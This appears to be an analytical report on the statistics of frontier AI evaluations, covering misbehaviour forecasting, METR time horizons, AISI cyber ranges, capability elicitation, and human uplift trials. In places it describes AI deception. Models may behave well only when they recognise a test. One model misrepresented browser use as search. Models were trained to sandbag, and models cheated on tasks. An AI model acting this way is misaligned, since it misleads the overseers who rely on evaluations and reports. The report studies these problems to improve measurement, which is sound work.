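Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 2% of all others. An evaluator runs 100,000 tests, and the model classifies 99.99% of them correctly. It can misbehave in only the remaining ten, so there is an 82% chance that the evaluator sees no misbehaviour. In that case, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the misbehaviour rate. If the model also mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 1.9% of real conversations, about 630 times the bound.

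The bound is correct for recognisable tests, and running a million of them would only tighten it. The example assumes an extreme change in behaviour, and a real model may change much less, or in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has realised that its actions have no real consequences. Comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use requires prompts that it can't easily recognise as tests.

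Williams and colleagues picked random user messages from past ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had a model write the next answer. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

The replays also correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was right in 7 of the 13. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

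The awareness comparison is less conclusive for new models because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, while a new model tested before release has to continue conversations that its predecessor began. Li and colleagues found that transcripts still showed traces of the original model after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. A new model might therefore notice that the earlier answers aren't its own, though two versions from the same family may differ little.

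Replaying conversations also requires a great many of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside groups can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Evaluators still need artificial tests for rare attacks and for dangerous abilities that few users ask about.

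### Fixing the rules before the runs

An evaluator who sees all three horizons before choosing a rule can pick the rule that gives the most convenient one. A developer could report 11.3 hours to make its model look safe, or 270 hours to impress investors. Registering the rule in advance prevents this. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also published the results under the alternative rules.

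Rules for excluding tasks need the same protection. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read failed attempts and found seven tasks that were faulty or ambiguous. Removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because reading only failures could reveal faults that made tasks too hard but not faults that made them too easy. It kept the original figure as its main result and showed that the exclusion raised GPT-5's horizon by about the same percentage. A plan could instead require reviewers to read a random sample of passes and failures, without knowing which model produced them.

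Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and then changed them twice. They filed the first version in March 2026, before the model's release. In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they improved their software and registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found two errors in the figures for the rival methods. The table shows for how many kinds of misbehaviour the replay forecast was better, with the p-value for its average advantage:

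| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against OpenAI's usual test |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, errors corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Registration let readers see what changed and when, though it didn't prevent the errors. Both corrections weakened the case for the replay method. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say readers should not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. On average, the replays forecast no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

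The main objection to fixing everything in advance is that models do things nobody planned for. METR added several of MALT's labels, including the one for evaluation awareness, only after finding the behaviour in transcripts. Even a familiar category like cheating can be unclear. On one task, models often tried to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledges the label is debatable. An evaluator who had registered a narrow definition would have had to follow a poor rule or depart from the plan.

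Some later judgement is therefore unavoidable, but a plan can limit its influence on the result. It can name a default rule, commit the evaluator to publishing the results under the alternatives, and require that people decide unclear cases without knowing how each decision would change the horizon. Keeping the transcripts lets others check those decisions. The plan can also specify when the evaluator will give no single estimate, for instance when the estimates under two reasonable rules differ by more than a factor of two. With that threshold, METR would have reported a single horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

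## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range: ten attempts at one long task

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an AI agent tries to take over. Each range is a single long task, and AISI typically runs a model on it about ten times, whereas METR spreads a model's attempts over 228 tasks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began building ranges because the short hacking puzzles it had used before were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that defenders use.

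One of the ranges, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers on four connected networks. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI had first reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the May post doesn't explain the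 change.

### Whether it can, and how often

With only ten attempts, the usual formula for the standard error is unreliable, so statisticians use an exact interval. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. This interval runs from 7% to 65%. For 6 successes in 10, it runs from 26% to 88%.

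The newer checkpoint finished the task in six of ten attempts and the older one in three, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the 20 attempts were divided at random into two groups of ten, the nine successes would split at least this unevenly 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would give a significant result only about one time in eight. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take nearly 50 attempts each.

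A single success, on the other hand, is enough to show that the model can take over this network, if the transcript shows a real attack and not an exploited fault in the simulation. A chain of 32 steps is hard to complete by guessing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard to compare models on many shorter tasks. To exclude lucky successes, it counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. That makes sense for following a trend, but it would miss many rare abilities. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would meet the standard only 8% of the time.

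The model's success rate still matters for estimating the danger. At a success rate of 7%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 65% the attacker almost certainly will. This assumes that attempts are independent, as they are when AISI resets the range. On a real network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

Some evaluators publish both kinds of result. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer scenarios. The first number describes what the model can do and the second how often it succeeds, but they can't be compared directly because they come from different tasks.

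### One network or many

For a claim about company networks in general, the networks are the units, so ten attempts on one network are a sample of one.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, an average of 45%. Treating the two ranges as a random sample of networks gives a standard error of 15 percentage points. With only two ranges, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two or so, so it covers every possible rate from 0% to 100%. A thousand attempts on each range would hardly change this if the two rates stayed at 60% and 30%.

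Later results show that success on one network can be a poor predictor of success on another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a harder range, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

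The two newer models broke in on every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The exact interval for 11 of 11 is 72% to 100%. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, the lower limit drops to 62%. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to how the attack was going. But longer runs are more likely to hit such a fault, and a run may be long because the model is stuck.

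A larger problem was a setup error that, in every run, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who starts partly inside the network. Researchers can tell from logs which runs used the extra access, but not whether those runs would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside, which will let it study the effect of the starting position.

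Building a new network takes far more work than running another attempt. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected it to resist every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so ten more would cost about $1,700. This difference makes it tempting to add attempts, even when the decision depends on how a model would perform on networks that nobody has simulated.

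Officials still have to make that decision. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. He warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. He bases this partly on the security practices his agency commonly sees, which is information about company networks in general that the runs can't provide.

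### Recording how far each attempt got

If AISI had recorded only whether an attempt finished, Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on The Last Ones, the same as a model that never completed the first step. Counting steps shows that it completed an average of 16 out of 32. Steps can differ greatly in difficulty, though, so half the steps may be much less than half the work.

Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 steps. Three of its ten attempts reached all 32, so the other seven averaged about (220 − 96)/7, or 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts that finished. Comparing 18 with 16 is slightly biased against Mythos Preview, because it leaves out that model's best attempts but none of Opus 4.6's. Publishing the step count for every attempt would show whether the seven failures stopped at the same obstacle or at different ones.

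Ten attempts at 32 steps produce 320 recorded outcomes, but these are far from independent. The steps form a chain, so a model that gets stuck at step 18 usually fails all the later ones too. Treating the outcomes as independent would give a standard error of 0.8 steps for the average of 22. Because three attempts completed all 32 steps, the standard error is at least 2.2 steps, and differences among the other seven would increase it. The 320 outcomes therefore contain no more information about the average than roughly 46 independent ones would.

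The chain also makes the completion rate very sensitive to small improvements at each step. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. An increase of about two percentage points in the pass rate for each step would double the completion rate, so a sudden jump in completions can come from a gradual improvement in skill.

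Step records are most useful for explaining a failure. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint could not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so its attempts provided almost no information about how well it could attack the equipment itself. AISI could test that by starting some attempts with the earlier steps already complete. Without such starts, as The Decoder notes about the ranges in general, the results can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

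### What a token limit hides

An attempt ends when the model succeeds, gives up or reaches the evaluator's limit. AISI usually sets the limit in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. An attempt that reaches the limit is unfinished and might have succeeded with a higher one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had set the limit at 10 million, Mythos Preview would probably have scored 0 of 10, and more attempts at that limit would have made it look more certain that the model couldn't finish the task.

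The remedy is to report a curve. For any budget t, the evaluator calculates

success within t tokens = attempts that finished using at most t tokens / all attempts

One set of attempts with a high token limit also gives the result for every lower limit, as long as the log records how many tokens each attempt had used when it finished. The results for lower limits may be too pessimistic if the model is told its budget and paces itself. The attempts can't show how the model would perform above the limit. If performance is still rising at the limit, the last value is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more tokens.

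The number of attempts can also change along the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI's averages cover 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but five up to 100 million. None of the five finished, which is compatible with a completion rate of up to 45% by the calculation used for clean refusal tests.

McFadyen and colleagues calculate how steeply each curve rises at its end by comparing the scores at the full budget and at half of it. They call growth weak if it is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five models had weak growth, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had already completed most of the steps.

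This is a fragile way to identify a plateau with five attempts at a single task. One extra step in one attempt raises the average score by 1/160, or 0.6 points. Gaining 0.6 points while the budget doubles is a rate of about 2 points per tenfold increase, which is already above the threshold. A plateau therefore means that none of the five attempts gained a step in the second half of its budget. That could easily happen by chance to a model that makes slow progress late in an attempt.

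A low token limit also rules out the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. On AISI's separate collection of shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. The longest task in that collection takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

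AISI still uses the limit of 2.5 million for its main trend. Without a limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that their horizon can't be calculated, and changing the limit would make old and new results hard to compare. These reasons justify using a low limit to follow a trend, but not treating the result as the most a model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring both ends of the curve, because the low end shows what attackers with little money could achieve and the high end shows what well-funded attackers could.

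The evaluator must also decide how to divide the tokens between attempts. One attempt with 100 million tokens costs about the same as ten with 10 million each, but on The Last Ones the ten short attempts would all have failed. Short attempts work better for tasks that need a new idea more than a long effort. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget between ten attempts instead of using it all on one, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

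Time and cost can still reveal differences between models after success rates reach their maximum. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6.

### When a failure shows inability

Elicitation matters most when no attempt succeeds. Kaur's paper on red-teaming describes a test procedure by two probabilities. q1 is the probability that the procedure produces a success if the model has the ability, and q0 is the probability that it appears to produce one if the model doesn't, for instance because of a scoring error. The odds that the model has the ability are multiplied by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0) if no attempt succeeds, and by q1/q0 if one appears to succeed.

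This table shows the effect on an official who starts out thinking it equally likely that the model does or doesn't have the ability:

| Procedure | q1 | q0 | Belief after a success | Belief after no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation | 90% | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| Weak elicitation | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Token limit far too low | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |

A success is strong evidence that a model can do a task even when elicitation is weak, but failures are strong evidence that it can't only when elicitation is strong. Suppose a model would finish The Last Ones 30% of the time with 100 million tokens per attempt. Ten attempts with that budget would have a 97% chance of including at least one success, so q1 is high. With 10 million tokens per attempt, q1 is close to zero, and even a thousand failures would provide almost no evidence about what the model could do with a larger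 budget.

Evaluators rarely know q1, because measuring it requires a model that certainly has the ability. Laboratories solve a similar problem with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance that a test should detect. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, created such controls by training models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They knew what each model could do with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability an elicitation method recovered without it.

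Further training on a few high-quality worked examples often recovered the full ability. It sometimes also unlocked abilities that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords. The method was less reliable without good examples, which is likely to be a problem when a model can do things that no available expert can demonstrate.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden abilities harder to recover. Better prompts still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the ability to write code. An evaluator who had validated a prompting method on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much for programming, and probably for a cyber range too.

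*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team of evaluators could tell which models other researchers had trained to underperform. The team couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A higher score after training was therefore weak evidence that a model had been hiding abilities, which is a problem of a high q0. If the evaluator only wants to know what the model can do after such training, the higher score is useful whatever its cause.

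These controls have their own limits. Researchers hid the models' abilities through training, and further training may undo that more easily than it can supply what an ordinary model lacks, such as better tools or a better way of keeping notes. The tasks were also much shorter than a 20-hour attack.

A simpler positive control for a cyber range is a model that is known to finish it. The Astra runs show that Zero Energy was solvable and that the software worked, so a broken range can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. Sol may still have lacked suitable instructions or enough tokens. No AI model could serve as a positive control for Cooling Tower until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished it.

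A model's failure is therefore good evidence of inability when another system has succeeded under the same conditions, the model reached the part in question and kept trying, and its progress stopped well before the limit. Even then, the evidence applies only to that version of the model with that scaffold. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

### Borrowing strength from other tests

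An evaluator who can't run more attempts may be able to use results from other models or ranges. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's method for doing this, designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The method is a Bayesian version of the mixed models that NIST uses for benchmarks, with a prior for every unknown quantity, including how much success rates vary between groups.

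Consider a model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts on a new range after averaging 50% on many similar ones. An analyst could use only the new result and estimate 30%, or assume that all ranges are equally hard and combine everything. HiBayES uses partial pooling, which gives an estimate in between. In a simplified version, the new result gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the average of the other ranges gets the rest. Here s is the standard error of the new result, about 14.5 points, and τ is the standard deviation of true success rates between ranges.

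If τ is 10 points, the new result gets a weight of 32%, and the estimate is 44% with a standard error of 8 points. If τ is 30 points, the weight is 81%, and the estimate is 34% with a standard error of 13 points. The estimate with τ at 10 points looks almost twice as precise as one from the ten attempts alone, but the extra precision comes from assuming that the ranges are similar, not from more runs of the model.

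The analyst can estimate τ from the data when there are many ranges, but data from only two or three contain very little information about it, so the answer depends mainly on the prior. The method also assumes that the ranges are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect any range to be harder than the others. This assumption is false here because AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but pooling those attempts with its excellent results on The Last Ones would raise the estimate for Zero Energy.

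Adding a term to the model for how well a network is protected would not separate the effect of protection from Zero Energy's other differences, because only one range is well protected and the other two are weakly protected. At a minimum, the analyst should repeat the calculation with several plausible values of τ and publish all the answers. If they differ enough to change the decision, AISI needs another network.

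## A laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

A cyber range tests what a model can do by itself. In biology, the more common worry is that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Evaluators call this help uplift, and measuring it directly requires a trial with people. Unlike a model, which can start every attempt from the same state, a person who has learned a technique with AI can't unlearn it and try again without AI. Each person can therefore be tested under only one condition, like a plot in Fisher's field trials, and the evaluator has to assign the conditions at random.

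### 153 people and nine completions

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind. Most earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions.

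An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone, without technical instruction, on five tasks that used low-risk materials to imitate parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

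The main endpoint (the outcome on which a trial's main comparison rests) was completing all three core tasks. In more than 22,000 hours of laboratory work, nine people did so, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI's effect might therefore have been anything from cutting the rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

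### An endpoint that few people reach

The other 144 participants all count as failures, whether they stopped just short of the end or hardly began. This is a floor effect. When nearly everyone gets the lowest possible score, the score contains little information about who did better.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how much this matters. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs

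n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

people per group. If AI doubles the success rate, the required number depends heavily on the rate without AI:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 40 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | about 90 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

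Whether the trial was too small depends on which effects matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend planning for the smallest effect of safety concern, with 95% power, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough by that standard, since detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% takes only about 50 people per group. Its upper limit of 2.62 is evidence against a fivefold increase, and the interval also excludes an absolute increase of more than 7 percentage points.

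Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to set such a limit in advance and run an equivalence test to determine whether the data rule out any effect beyond it. Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which tests only whether the AI group did better. Their result does not rule out a doubling, which could still matter if many people attempted the work.

### What the planners expected

Hong and colleagues had done a power calculation, but their assumptions about the tasks were too optimistic:

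| | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First core task | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers planned for 90% power with a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage for the AI group. Detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% then requires about 75 people per group, while detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 350 per group.

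The assumed completion rate for the internet group was nearly right for the first core task and far too high for the other two. Since 12% of the group completed the third task, at most 12% could have reached the combined endpoint of completing all three.

Expert opinion might not have corrected the plan. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the result. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%, which would have implied about 280 people per group. But Active Site contacted the forecasters only in August 2025, the trial's last month.

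A larger pilot could have helped. If 30 people had tried the tasks without AI, about two would have completed all three. If the true rate were 18.8%, two or fewer people would complete all three only 6% of the time. But a pilot of that size would have added another eight weeks, and a shorter one might not have shown how many people eventually finish.

The researchers relaxed some requirements. On the second day, they let people who had nearly passed the opening exercise move on. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it reliably. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't choose a pass mark that favoured either one. Even with these changes, few participants reached the combined endpoint.

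### Progress short of completion

The main endpoint used only a small part of the data Hong and colleagues had recorded. They had recorded success or failure on each of the five tasks, a preregistered milestone for partial progress, dates, numbers of attempts, requests for materials and AI transcripts. These data allowed them to run two kinds of Bayesian analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

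One analysis combined the final results of all five tasks. In simplified form, the model is

log odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

The skill term accounts for the correlation between one person's five results. The effect of AI can differ between tasks, and the model estimates these effects by partial pooling across tasks, as AISI does across cyber ranges in small evaluations.

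For a typical task of this kind, the model's estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. These figures depend on the assumption that results on each of the five tasks are informative about the others and about similar tasks. One of the five was a basic handling exercise that about 80% of people passed. If AI helps with simple procedures but gives bad advice on difficult ones, an average over both could be a poor guide to performance on the whole sequence.

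That is a concern here, because the AI group did slightly worse on the second core task and on the full sequence. The model's estimate is nevertheless that AI multiplies completion of the full sequence by 1.32, because results on other tasks pull the estimate above 1. Pooling narrowed the interval for completing the full sequence from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. Nearly all the added precision was about whether AI makes people less successful. The upper limit, which matters most for a safety decision, barely changed.

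The other analysis used 22 steps across four of the tasks, from starting work to final success. It assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting beyond each step in a task by the same factor. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

These are far from independent, like the steps of AISI's cyber range. The assumption of a constant effect is also doubtful, because AI may have helped people start the second core task without helping them finish it. AI users made their first request for materials sooner, but they were about as likely as the others to request the right ones, and slightly fewer of them finished.

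Defining the steps afterwards also gave the researchers some freedom in choosing thresholds. On the preregistered milestone for the third core task, the internet group led 13.2% to 13.0%. The later analysis used a lower threshold for the corresponding step, on which the AI group led.

The clearest sign of benefit was on the first core task, growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable than its p-value suggests, because having AI could affect who keeps attending. Hong and colleagues' main analysis avoids this problem by keeping everyone in their assigned group and counting dropouts as failures.

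A milestone would have been a more sensitive main endpoint than completion. In the internet group, 24% reached the milestone for the second core task, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 60 people per group. But a result on that milestone would have been less direct evidence of whether AI enables novices to do the whole job. A plan could keep completion as the main endpoint and name an earlier stage, with its own analysis, as the fallback if completions are rare.

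### Other people, other tasks, newer models

Random assignment supports a claim about the people in the trial, with the tools they had at the time. It can't show what AI would do for trained biologists, because none took part. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' performance in growing cells, but 84% of participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale, so there was little variation in experience to study.

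The trial also did not cover everything a novice would need to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the tasks were separate exercises instead of a continuous project. Someone working alone would also have to obtain equipment, which would make the work harder, but could take longer than eight weeks, which would make it easier. Testing more participants in the same setting would not show which difference matters more.

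The choice of task can change the conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials don't contradict each other, because a model can supply most of a written answer, while laboratory work also requires a person to carry out the advice and notice when something has gone wrong.

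Practical skill was one obstacle, but the models also often gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report from the saved transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. Researchers could therefore use the transcripts to partly update the trial's findings without recruiting anyone. But they can't tell from them what the original participants would have done with better answers, because different advice would have led to different experiments and follow-up questions.

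No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting experimental data and reports improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It tests AI agents, so it does not show how much a novice could achieve with them.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift from new models with a regression on their benchmark scores. Estimating that relationship requires several trials with different models. Parry and colleagues instead asked their forecasters about repeats of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted a median completion rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a repeat of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a rise to 11%.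 A new trial therefore needs a larger sample or a more common endpoint, as well as newer models.

### Problems that recur in trials with people

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports many of the same difficulties, based on interviews with 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. Hong co-wrote the paper, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, while Hong's trial was under way. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so problems specific to developers' internal trials may be missing.

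Models can change during a study. One interviewee said that the same model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. In Hong's trial, the changes were disclosed. The AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Everyone in the group got access at the same time, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models. The logs can't separate GPT-5's contribution from the effect of the weeks of practice participants had gained by the time it arrived.

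Paskov and colleagues report proposals that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a system and label every change. This would make the treatment clear, but researchers would be testing an older system. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's senior authors, argues for a regular series of trials, perhaps every six months, alongside benchmarks for each release. Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR thinks that skilled staff are harder to find than money and that later trials could be faster.

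People in the control group may also use AI against the rules. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers, kept the groups in separate rooms and asked about violations at the end. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional use, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, they would have reduced the measured effect by only about 5%. More people could have used AI without admitting it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend an amnesty after the study, so that participants can report violations without losing pay. They also warn that rewards for success, which make people try harder, give the control group a reason to cheat.

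People also differ in how well they use AI, and their skill changes over time. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models spot problems. Interviewees suggest measuring AI skill before the trial and balancing it between the groups. The trial's four-hour introductory training gave everyone a common start, but it may have been too short for the results to show what a practised user could do.

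Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. Assessors who don't know which participants had AI can prevent biased scoring, but they can't prevent this effect. Statistical adjustment can help with dropouts or rule-breaking if the researchers kept good records, though Paskov and colleagues stress that it can't replace a sound design. Adjustment is least useful when people never join the study. Hong and colleagues accepted only people willing to work in either group, and METR has met a growing number of software developers who refuse to work without AI.

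## METR's second developer experiment: tasks that never entered the data

METR ran into these refusals while measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. It studies developers because programming is a large part of AI research. If AI makes programming much faster, companies could build better AI sooner, which could speed up the work again. The participants are open-source developers, who work on software that anyone can read and modify, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI companies.

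*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task, and they recorded how long it took. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out.

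Becker and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

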